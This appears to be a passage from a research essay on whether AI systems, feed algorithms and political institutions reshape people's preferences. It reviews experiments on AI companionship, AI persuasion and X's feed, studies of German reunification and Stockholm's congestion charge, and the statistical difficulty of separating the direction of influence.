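The best longitudinal evidence concerns how much people want AI companionship. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted a language model's internal activity to make five versions, with styles ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to one version, and participants talked with it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

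The researchers distinguished liking, the pleasure people get from something, from wanting, the urge to continue with it. The two usually occur together but can separate, as in addiction. Participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale in the first session, and 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. But people who talked to warm versions felt sadder when conversations ended, a sign of wanting, and this difference grew over the month. At the end, they were also 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. The warm versions had no detectable benefit for their emotional or social health.

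Alongside the main trial, Kirk and colleagues ran a one-conversation experiment with 1,506 other people. A month later, the warm versions of the AI had no detectable effect on these participants' wish for AI companionship, so a one-conversation experiment alone would have missed the effect found in the main trial.

About 23% of the participants in the month-long trial came to want the AI more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that one more person would develop this pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one. The effect is modest, and some of the evidence for wanting has other possible explanations. For example, sadness rose most in the final week, when participants knew they were about to lose access. But the pattern matters for any measure that relies on what people ask for. A company tracking demand for such companions would see it grow and could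 say that it was giving people more of what they wanted.

A second trial found that AI can also change whom people want to talk to. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), working with OpenAI, had 981 people talk with ChatGPT every day for 28 days (*AI emotional support is better only when chosen*). Preferences for discussing personal matters shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations had turned personal.

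In the same researchers' shorter experiments, participants spent five minutes discussing an emotional experience with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI over a stranger next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a stranger. The difference appeared even among people who had initially asked for a human.

### Switching a feed on and off

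People have used algorithmic feeds for much longer than chatbots, but experiments on these feeds have often found no political effects. A field experiment on the social network X suggests one reason. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned US users in the summer of 2023 to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one. The chronological feed shows only posts from accounts the user follows, newest first. Participants stayed on their assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the final survey.

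About three-quarters of them had been using the algorithmic feed already, so the experiment tested what happens when the algorithm goes off as well as when it goes on. These are the differences from people who stayed on their original feed, in percentage points:

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
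| Considers the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects in the first column are statistically distinguishable from zero, though imprecise. The one on Trump could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10 points. None of the effects in the second column is distinguishable from zero, even though the second test had three times as many people and would probably have detected a reversal of the same size. Neither change of feed affected which party people identified with.

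Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm shows users posts from accounts they don't follow, and on X it favoured conservative political activists. Some users then followed those activists. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, so the activists' posts still appear after the algorithm is turned off. The researchers found that, after the seven weeks, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm would contain 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

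A study that only switches a system off can therefore miss most of the system's effect. This would also happen in the original fully responsive city, where persuasion doesn't wear off. Suppose researchers arrived at period ten, when residents want 10.7 units, and switched off the persuasion system for half of them. That half would go on wanting 10.7 units while the others fell towards zero. However long the study ran, the difference between the two halves could never exceed 10.7 units, although the system had already moved everyone by 89.3.

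In large experiments during the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta moved Facebook and Instagram users from an algorithmic to a chronological feed. Users saw different political content and spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes didn't detectably change. Other studies with Meta found no effect on polarisation from removing reshared posts or showing less content from like-minded sources. These results are good evidence about what would happen if Meta made such changes now, but much weaker evidence about how its algorithms had affected users' opinions over the previous ten years.

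Followed accounts may not be the whole explanation. The X researchers could not randomise which feed people had been using beforehand, and those who had chosen the chronological one were older and better educated. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but the two groups might also differ in ways the surveys did not record. Facebook in 2020 and X in 2023 were also different platforms with different owners. The explanation does fit a 2018 experiment in which people left Facebook altogether, losing both the accounts they followed and the algorithm, and became less politically polarised.

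Researchers can also replace one algorithm with another. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a six-month trial in which 9,386 people installed a browser extension that either left their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds alone or reordered them with one of five algorithms, most of them designed to reduce hostility between parties. On a 100-degree scale of warmth, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees. The researchers found no effect on empathy with the other side, support for partisan violence or knowledge of the news.

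A shift of 1.5 degrees over six months is small, although Stray and colleagues compare it to two and a half years of the long-term rise in US polarisation. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and participants' friends and the people who write popular posts still used the platforms' own rankings, so changing the ranking for everyone might have a larger effect. Earlier algorithms had also influenced participants' opinions and which accounts they followed before the trial began, and the trial doesn't measure that influence.

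Software, as well as people, can make an effect last. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a Chinese short-video platform that wanted its users to get more sleep. For a week, between 1 and 5 a.m., it gave extra weight to videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed, stopping for each user once one had appeared. Night-time use rose by 14.75% compared with a control group and was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later.

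Luo and colleagues think the recommender learned from the campaign that many users liked celebrity videos, and then offered them more entertainment of related kinds. On this account, the platform became better at serving users' tastes, which hadn't changed. Users also watched a larger share of what the platform offered in almost every category. Better matching could explain this, though some tastes may have changed as well. Either way, a researcher would be wrong to attribute all the extra viewing in week eight to a lasting change in people, because some of it came from what the recommender had learned.

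### Which of these outcomes are preferences

These studies measure quite different things, and only some of them correspond to what the library model calls *P*.

Agreement with a policy is the most common outcome. It can change without any change in a person's aims, as with the voter who backed repeal of the estate tax to help small farmers. In the debater experiments, changed beliefs seem to explain much of the shift in opinion. Across conditions, the number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far opinions moved. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart. Researchers could test whether aims had changed as well by correcting the false claims afterwards and seeing whether opinions went back. If they did, the conversation would have changed people's beliefs, which would have harmed their influence in a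 different way than a change in their aims.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI systems ask people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the next. The approaches that changed the most minds differed from those that gained the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause.

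In the library example, this would be a campaign that persuaded residents to write to the council asking for more libraries, which they already wanted. *P* wouldn't change, but the council might well spend more on libraries. An analyst who looked only for changes in preferences would miss an AI system that determined which existing preferences politicians heard about.

The X experiment measured several kinds of outcome. Whether inflation or health care matters more is a question of priorities, which a person can change without changing her view on any particular policy. A study like Gilens and Page's, which compares opinion on each proposal with what the government did, would not record such a change. Views on the Trump investigations are partly beliefs about whether prosecutors acted fairly. Party identification is closer to a lasting commitment, and it was the outcome that didn't change.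 Seven weeks is too short to rule out a later change, since people who come to share a party's priorities might eventually identify with it.

The companionship trials come closest to measuring wants directly, but learning explains some of the change they found. After five minutes with an AI, participants in Shi and colleagues' experiments thought it more supportive and less judgemental than they had expected. Those who had asked for a human then rated its emotional support as highly as those who preferred AI had rated it before the conversation. It is reasonable to choose something again after finding it better than expected, and most people would not call that a loss of influence. Learning is harder to reconcile with Kirk and colleagues' results, in which participants' enjoyment of a warm companion declined as their wish for more AI companionship grew. If they had been learning that it was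 good company, their enjoyment should have held up.

Conversations with AI have large initial effects on people's policy opinions, but these seem to come largely from changes in belief. Where researchers have followed people up, most of the effect had disappeared within months. Changes in tastes and values are a more worrying kind of change, but the evidence for them shows smaller effects, covers shorter periods or, for moral judgements, comes from very few people.

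### A trial of long-run shaping

To measure long-run shaping, researchers would have to randomise people before they first used a system. They could recruit people who were about to get their first AI assistant, while there are still enough of them. Half would receive the ordinary product and half a neutral substitute, perhaps the same model instructed to present the main opposing views and volunteer none of its own. Ethics committees would probably not allow a study that targeted people with a political campaign for years, and this design would not require one.

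The trial should last several years and, most importantly, have people stop using the ordinary assistant at different times. Some would switch to the substitute after a month, others after a year and others after three years, and researchers would keep surveying all of them for at least two more years. At the switch, researchers would also erase the assistant's stored memory of half the people in each group, to separate what the software had retained from what the people had retained.

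The surveys would need to ask about beliefs, priorities and wants separately. For example, participants could estimate what a library costs to run and say how much libraries matter to them compared with buses. Then, after everyone had read the same page of facts, they could say how they would divide a fixed budget. If the groups differed in their cost estimates but not in how they divided the budget, the assistant would mainly have changed their beliefs.

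Such a trial would need about 3,500 people in each group at the end to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference on a 100-point scale, if individual answers vary with a standard deviation of 30 points. Long studies lose many participants. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, 16,823 people answered the first survey and 3,739 answered the last, less than six months later. At that rate, each group would have to start with about 16,000 people, and more if the researchers assigned whole towns to one version so that neighbours didn't pass on the effects. Only the companies that run the assistants could easily reach so many new users, so outside researchers would need control of the random assignment and access to the data.

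The most important result would come from the people who stopped after three years. If they returned to the comparison group's views as quickly as those who stopped after a month, the effects of AI systems would last only about as long as people kept using them. If their views didn't move back, the small effects that researchers now find persisting after one conversation would have been adding up.

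## Whether the two directions of influence can be told apart in data

A trial like that would take at least five years. Until someone runs one, the best evidence that outcomes reshape preferences comes from events that changed people's institutions for reasons largely unrelated to what those people wanted.

### East and West Germans after reunification

In 1945 the Allies divided Germany along a line that had nothing to do with Germans' views on the welfare state. East Germans lived under a communist government for the next 45 years, and since 1990 they have shared West Germany's institutions. In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006) used a survey that follows the same German households from year to year. In 1997 and 2002, interviewers asked who should provide financial security for families, the unemployed, the sick, the old and people who need care. In 1997, East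 Germans were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely than West Germans with similar incomes, jobs and education to want the state to provide all or most of it.

The gap was widest among people who had lived longest under communism. It was 3 to 11 points for those born after 1975, and 21 to 49 points for those born in 1930 or earlier. It also narrowed by 2.3 to 6.9 points between 1997 and 2002. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln attribute about two thirds of the narrowing to people changing their minds, and the rest to younger people replacing older ones.

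*The Separation and Reunification of Germany* (Becker, Mergele and Woessmann, 2020) argues that East and West Germans were never comparable. The two regions already differed socially and economically before the war, and a fifth of East Germans, who were not typical of the population, fled west before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. But if East and West Germans held different views only because supporters of free markets had left the East, the remaining East Germans would have had no reason to change their views after 1990, and many did. The objection therefore makes the size of communism's effect uncertain, but it doesn't explain why people's views changed under the new system.

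Some of the gap also reflects self-interest, because East German states receive large transfers from the rest of the country and people who benefit from state spending tend to favour it. Adjusting for these transfers cut the estimated East German effect by more than a third on the question about unemployment and by less on the others.

Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that the gap would close 20 to 40 years after reunification if it kept shrinking at the same rate, but the narrowing slowed. When interviewers asked the questions again in 2017, East Germans still leaned further towards the state. Since 2002 both groups had moved towards the state on most questions, but the views of individual East and West Germans had not, on average, converged significantly. Even among people born after reunification, those with East German parents were more likely to favour a strong state. The library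 model's constant rate of adaptation is too simple for a case like this, where the gap narrowed fairly quickly at first and then, on most questions, hardly at all.

### Years lived under democracy

Living under democracy also seems to increase people's support for it. *On the endogeneity of political preferences* (Fuchs-Schündeln and Schündeln, 2015) compares people in the same country and year who had lived under democracy for different lengths of time. In a country that became democratic 40 years ago, for example, a 50-year-old has lived under democracy for 40 years and a 20-year-old for 20. Across 380,000 survey responses from 104 countries, about 8.5 more years of democracy raised support for it by as much as the difference in support between people with primary and secondary education.

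Acemoglu, Ajzenman and colleagues (2023) found in *(Successful) Democracies Breed Their Own Support* that the effect of living under democracy on support for it depends on how well the democracy works. In surveys from 110 countries, ten more years of democracy raised support by about 4% of a standard deviation, which is small but more than half of the difference between the United States and Argentina. Almost all of the increase came from years in which the democracy delivered growth, peace, public services or low corruption, and years under an unsuccessful democracy had no significant effect.

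Something else might have made a country both more democratic and more supportive of democracy, so Acemoglu and colleagues tested for effects that living under democracy should not have. Democracy before a person's birth did not affect her support for it, and democracy during her life did not affect her views about family and neighbours. They also found similar results for immigrants, whose years under democracy depend on where they came from and how old they were when they moved.

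The two teams disagree about dictatorships. According to Goethe University Frankfurt's *Love for democracy takes time*, a summary of the 2015 research, people also grow more supportive of autocracies the longer they live in them. Acemoglu and colleagues found little sign of this, even for successful autocracies. This matters because people who come to support any system they live in have adapted to it, whereas people who support only systems that work may have learned something. But these respondents didn't lower their support after failures or respond less to each new success as evidence accumulated, as ideal learners would.

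In the same countries, citizens' support for democracy also seems to influence political and economic outcomes. Where more citizens supported it, coups and political instability were less likely, and growth held up better after economic shocks. Acemoglu and colleagues call these results suggestive.

### Stockholm's congestion charge

Preferences can also change within months. Stockholm's Social Democratic mayor had promised voters no road tolls, but after the 2002 election Sweden's Green party demanded a trial of congestion charging in the city in return for supporting a Social Democratic government. The trial began in January 2006, and traffic in and out of the inner city fell by about 22%.

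Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, compared six surveys that asked residents how they would vote in a referendum on Stockholm's congestion charge. Leaving out people who answered "don't know", 43% supported the charge in 2004 and 34% in 2005, shortly before the trial. Four months into the trial, support was 53%, which was also the share who voted yes in a referendum in September 2006. It rose to 65% in 2007 and 68% in 2011.

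Residents' beliefs about the charge's effect on congestion changed little, and by 2011 had fallen back to roughly their 2004 level, which counts against the popular explanation that support grew because residents saw the charge working. Even among people who thought the charge had no effect, support more than tripled from its lowest point. Among drivers who often paid, it rose from 15% to 53%. Eliasson suggests that people resist change in any direction, so the charge gained support as it became the status quo, and that they came to see it more as an environmental measure and less as a tax.

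*The development of public attitudes towards the Stockholm congestion trial* found that the tone of press coverage improved at the same time as public opinion. Journalists may have persuaded their readers or followed them, and we can't tell which from the timing alone. Experience of the charge probably mattered, since people in Helsinki and Lyon, who had similar environmental concerns but no charge, viewed the idea much as Stockholmers had before the trial.

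Opponents of the charge had asked for the referendum because they expected to win it. Judging by the 2005 survey, they would have won by about two to one if the vote had come before the trial. Either way, the city would have done what its voters wanted at the time of the vote. A researcher who studied only the referendum would see a government following public opinion, and would miss that the charge had helped create the majority that voted to keep it.

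Asking residents afterwards whether their views had changed would not have helped much. In 2006, 29% of respondents supported the charge and said they had become more positive about it. A year later, only 13% of respondents said they had become more positive during 2006.

### What a regression can and can't show

Germany and Stockholm are informative because something other than public opinion changed the outcome. Researchers usually have to work with data from periods when preferences and outcomes move together.

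Suppose a researcher has ten years of figures from the half-responsive city. Residents want 100 units of library spending, then 70, then 49, and the city spends 50, then 35, then 24.5. Spending falls by half a unit for every unit that wishes fall, so a regression of spending on wishes returns 0.5. If the persuasion system were twice as strong, residents would want 100, then 50, then 25, and the city would spend 50, then 25, then 12.5. The regression would still return 0.5, as it would if there were no persuasion. It correctly estimates *r*, the weight the administration gives to residents, but doesn't show who moves their wishes.

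She might try predicting next year's wishes instead. Wishes fall by 30% a year, which is what happens when *m* (the rate of adaptation) and *k* (the strength of persuasion) are both 0.2. But she would see the same figures if residents adapted three times as fast (*m* = 0.6) with no persuasion, or if they never adapted and persuasion were stronger (*k* = 0.3). No statistical method can tell these three cases apart, because they produce identical data.

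She could tell the two directions of influence apart if spending changed for a reason unrelated to anyone's wishes. Suppose a bequest adds 10 units to the library budget for one year. The following year, residents will want 2 units more than they otherwise would if *m* is 0.2, 6 units more if it is 0.6, and nothing extra if they don't adapt. The division of Germany and the Stockholm trial are larger, messier examples of such a change.

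Comparing many cities can make the two directions of influence even harder to tell apart. Suppose each administration has its own target, which the researcher doesn't know, and the targets vary as much as residents' starting wishes but are unrelated to them. In the first period, a regression across half-responsive cities correctly returns 0.5. By period ten, residents everywhere have moved most of the way to their administration's target, and the regression returns about 1, as it would if every administration ignored its residents. The administrations therefore look fully responsive, even though it was the residents who moved.

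### Adjusting for past outcomes

One remedy is to compare only cities that spent the same amount last year, but this can remove some of the effect the researcher is looking for, because past spending is partly a result of what residents wanted.

In the half-responsive city, if residents want one unit more this year, the city will spend 0.35 more next year. Most of this happens because residents still want some of the extra unit a year later. But 0.05 of it happens because the city spends more this year and residents get used to it. A researcher who holds this year's spending constant loses that part and gets 0.30, even if she knows the administration's target. If she doesn't know it, she can get the sign wrong, as these two half-responsive cities show:

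| | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
| What residents want in year one | 100 | 80 |
| The administration's target (unknown to the researcher) | 0 | 20 |
| Spending in year one | 50 | 50 |
| What residents want in year two | 70 | 62 |
| Spending in year two | 35 | 41 |

The cities spent the same in year one, so the researcher thinks they are a fair comparison. Residents of City B wanted 20 units less than those of City A, yet their city spent 6 units more the following year. She wrongly concludes that each extra unit of demand lowers spending by 0.3 units. City B spent more because its administration wanted to spend more, and comparing cities with equal spending guaranteed that the one whose residents wanted less would have the administration that wanted more.

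Medical researchers have a similar difficulty. Doctors may give more of a drug to patients with poor blood test results, and the drug then changes the next results. Researchers who ignore the results will confuse the drug's effect with the patient's condition, while those who simply adjust for them will remove any benefit the drug had through improving them. James Robins developed methods for treatments that vary over time in this way, and the political scientists Matthew Blackwell and Adam Glynn explained in 2018 how to apply them to political data.

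One of these methods estimates, for each city and year, how likely residents were to want what they did, given past spending and their earlier wishes. The researcher then gives more weight to cities where residents' current wishes were unlikely. In the weighted data, past spending no longer predicts what residents want, so she can leave it out of the final comparison and keep the 0.05. Another method works backwards. She estimates the effect of the latest wishes on spending, subtracts it, and looks for an effect of earlier wishes in what remains.

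Both methods require her to have measured everything that affects both residents' wishes and later spending. An administration's target affects both, so the methods would give correct results for the two cities only if she knew that one administration wanted 0 and the other 20. Residents' wishes must also still vary among cities with the same history. If persuasion has succeeded everywhere, none of those cities still has residents who want 100 units. Finally, what happens in one city must not affect the others.

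### Which moves first, opinion or policy

Political scientists have often tried to determine the direction of influence by checking whether opinion or policy changes first. Ahrens reviews several such studies, including Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro's 1983 study, and reports that shifts in opinion often predict later policy changes but not the other way around.

This may still be consistent with the evidence from Germany, because a study of short-term movements can easily miss a slow effect. In the German data, five years under the same institutions closed the gap by less than 7 points. Timing also can't show what caused opinion to move. If the administration of the fully responsive city needs a year to turn a survey into a budget, opinion will always fall before spending does, even though the administration's own persuasion system caused the whole decline.

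Dates can also mislead, because researchers usually date opinion by the survey and policy by its adoption. Joosten and Schakel point out in *Who Influences Whom?* that politicians have often been discussing a change before the survey, and that many survey questions are about proposals politicians have already made. Respondents may therefore be repeating what they heard from the politicians they appear to influence.

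Other researchers have used instruments, which are things that change opinion and can affect policy only by doing so. If a popular television series about a librarian made residents want 10 more units of spending, and the cities that broadcast it then spent 5 more, the researcher could conclude that *r* is 0.5 without knowing any administration's target. The studies Ahrens reviews used political institutions and the make-up of the electorate as instruments, and their results suggest that opinion affects policy. Good instruments are hard to find, though. An ageing electorate may want more spent on pensions, but pension spending will also rise under the existing rules as more people retire, even if opinion doesn't change.

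### The public as a thermostat

The thermostatic model, which Christopher Wlezien set out in 1995, includes both directions of influence. Governments respond when the public wants more or less of something, and the public adjusts its demands when governments act, just as people stop asking for heat once a room is warm. Ahrens reports considerable support for the model.

Survey questions about whether the government should spend more or less measure the gap between what people want and what they get. If residents always want 100 units of spending and spending rises from 50 to 60, the increase they want falls from 50 to 40. Policy has changed their answer without changing what they want, so this kind of response, called thermostatic, is not evidence that institutions shape preferences.

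If demand for extra spending falls by less than spending rose, residents could have adapted to the rise, or some of them could have missed it. Suppose residents adapt at a rate of 0.2. A 10-unit rise in city spending then makes them want 2 units more, so their demand for extra spending falls by 8 instead of 10. It would also fall by 8 if a fifth of residents never noticed the rise. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would need to ask what people think the city spends as well as whether it should spend more.

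In the model, falling demand for a service that is being cut may be a useful warning sign, because residents with stable wishes should ask for more of it. In the half-responsive city, spending falls from 50 to 35 in the second period, so residents who still wanted 100 units would ask for 65 more. They actually ask for 35 more, down from 50 the year before. Such a drop is a reason to find out what changed people's minds, even though it might have been the honest engineer.

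### Voters who follow their parties

Researchers have better evidence on how politicians influence voters, because researchers can control what voters hear. *Do Party positions affect the public's policy preferences?* (2019) describes experiments in which a random group of Germans learned where the parties stood on a child care subsidy or on student aid. Supporters of particular parties then moved towards their own party's position. In an American experiment that Ahrens reviews, state legislators sent constituents letters stating randomly chosen positions, and constituents tended to adopt those positions even when the letters gave no good reasons.

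After two Danish parties unexpectedly changed their position on unemployment insurance, their supporters became more hostile to the insurance, while supporters of other parties didn't. Gabriel Lenz argued in 2012 that voters often change their views when they learn where their party stands. If so, a match between voters' views and those of the politicians they elect is weak evidence that voters chose those politicians for their policies.

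Ahrens notes that voters who know a subject well, or whose values or material interests conflict with their party's new position, tend to keep their old view. According to Joosten and Schakel, Pablo Barberá and colleagues concluded from a 2019 study of Twitter that the public influences politicians more than the reverse. But that study concerned which issues people discussed, and citizens can force politicians to talk about petrol prices while still taking their opinions about petrol taxes from their party.

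Joosten and Schakel estimated influence in both directions from the same data. They compared what supporters of eight Dutch parties wanted the government to spend in eight policy areas with what those parties promised before three elections. In their preliminary results, parties responded most to supporters with low or middling education, while highly educated supporters were the most likely to adopt their party's position. The estimates adjust for earlier positions, so they have the same problem as the example of the two cities. They also use group averages, which can change because voters switch parties.

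If the pattern holds up, policy could match the wishes of well-off citizens partly because those citizens follow politicians' views more closely. Joosten and Schakel note that this would be a different problem from unequal influence and would need different solutions. The result also seems to conflict with Ahrens's expectation that politically sophisticated voters depend less on their party's guidance.

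### How the two bodies of evidence fit together

Ahrens finds a great deal of evidence that opinion affects policy, but most of it is correlational. The evidence that politicians shape opinion is smaller in scope but much stronger in design. That direction is easier to test because researchers can randomly assign what voters hear but not what an electorate wants, so the stronger evidence doesn't show that politicians have the greater influence.

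His picture of opinion as an "elastic corridor" can explain most of these findings. The Danish parties could move their supporters on the details of unemployment insurance because those were within the range they would accept. Stockholm's charge was initially outside the acceptable range, which then moved. On this account, who leads depends on the issue, and parties should have the most freedom on subjects few people follow, such as the rules for corporate takeovers.

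Researchers could test that prediction by estimating both directions separately for each kind of issue. The corridor itself is harder to test, because if a party takes an unpopular position and opinion follows, one can always say afterwards that the corridor was wide or that it stretched. Researchers would have to estimate its width before the party moved, perhaps by asking supporters which positions would make them vote for someone else.

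### When everyone uses the same systems

All of these designs depend on people or places that the influence did not reach. West Germans had never lived under communism, and Helsinki had no congestion charge. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) argue in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* that such comparison groups have almost disappeared for social media, because the few remaining non-users are unlike everyone else. Widely used AI assistants create the same difficulty. Researchers can still take a system away from some of its users, but this may not undo its earlier effects, as in the experiment with X's feed.

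People also affect one another. In an experiment that Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe, Facebook let some American users announce that they had voted and see how many others had done so. This produced about 60,000 extra votes among those users and another 280,000 among their friends. A study that only compared those users with users who weren't shown the feature would have missed most of the effect. In other experiments, which change some people's feeds, those people still see posts that their friends found through the old algorithm. This makes the two groups more alike and the estimated effect smaller. Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect most such errors to push estimates towards zero.

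Shared outcomes also make influence hard to measure, even among people who never talk to each other. Suppose a company in the fully responsive city switches on the persuasion system for a random half of residents, and the city spends the average of what everyone wants. The persuaded half want less, so the city spends less, and the other half gradually adapt to the lower spending. After ten periods, the persuaded residents want 28 units and the others want 66, so the measured difference is 38. But without the system everyone would still want 100, so the true effect on the persuaded half is 72.

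The company could avoid this by randomly assigning whole cities. Technology companies have long assigned clusters of connected users when testing their own products, according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, but joint studies with academics on social effects have assigned individuals. Assigning whole groups requires more participants, because a thousand residents of one city provide much less information than a thousand people in separate cities.

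An AI system that learns from its users also changes while researchers study it. A video recommender estimates what someone likes, she adjusts to what it offers, and it updates its estimate. Two people using the same assistant may soon get quite different responses because of what each told it earlier. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest combining experiments, long observational records, and methods that climate scientists and ecologists use to find causes in systems with many interacting parts. Agreement between methods that could fail for different reasons would be stronger evidence than a result from any one of them. But in the fully responsive city, spending and wishes are equal in every period, so no analysis of those two alone could separate the directions of influence.

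### Records to keep now

The most urgent task is to record what people want today, because researchers can't reconstruct it later. Stockholm residents misremembered their own views after a year. The German survey reached the East in the spring of 1990, months before reunification, but its interviewers didn't ask about the role of the state until 1997, so nobody knows how wide the gap was at the start. In new surveys, researchers should question the same people each time and keep the same wording. They should ask how much a city ought to spend and how much people think it does spend, as well as whether it should spend more.

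Companies should record when each place got each product. Facebook reached American colleges at different times, and researchers later used those differences to estimate its effect on students' mental health. For an AI assistant, the record would also need to cover each major version, its default settings, what its developers trained it to maximise and how they told it to respond when users raised political subjects. Better still, companies could introduce new versions town by town in random order.

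AI could make one part of the problem easier because a recommender chooses items using data that its owner can save, whereas nobody knows everything that led a newspaper to print a particular story. If the owner also saves the probability with which the system chose each item, researchers won't have to estimate the weights that Robins's method requires. They could then measure how the system changed what people want, but they would need other data to find out whether those wants changed what the city did. These records are extremely sensitive, so researchers would probably have to analyse them on secure systems without taking copies.

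Public bodies could help by recording what they wanted before they consulted anyone. A dated first draft of a budget, together with the surveys and AI advice that officials had already seen, would give researchers an estimate of the administration's target. The estimate would be imperfect, since officials who expect opposition may soften a proposal before writing it down. Governments should also keep a list of changes that nobody's preferences caused, such as floods, court rulings and grants set by formula, because these can serve the same purpose as the bequest.

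Finally, some groups would have to remain unexposed for several years. These should be whole towns that receive a neutral substitute or get a new system late. People who move between early and late towns would provide another comparison, much as immigrants did in the research on democracy. Researchers could compare towns to study library budgets, but not national laws, which apply to every town. For those, they would have to compare countries, and a country that introduces AI assistants late will probably differ from earlier adopters in many other ways.
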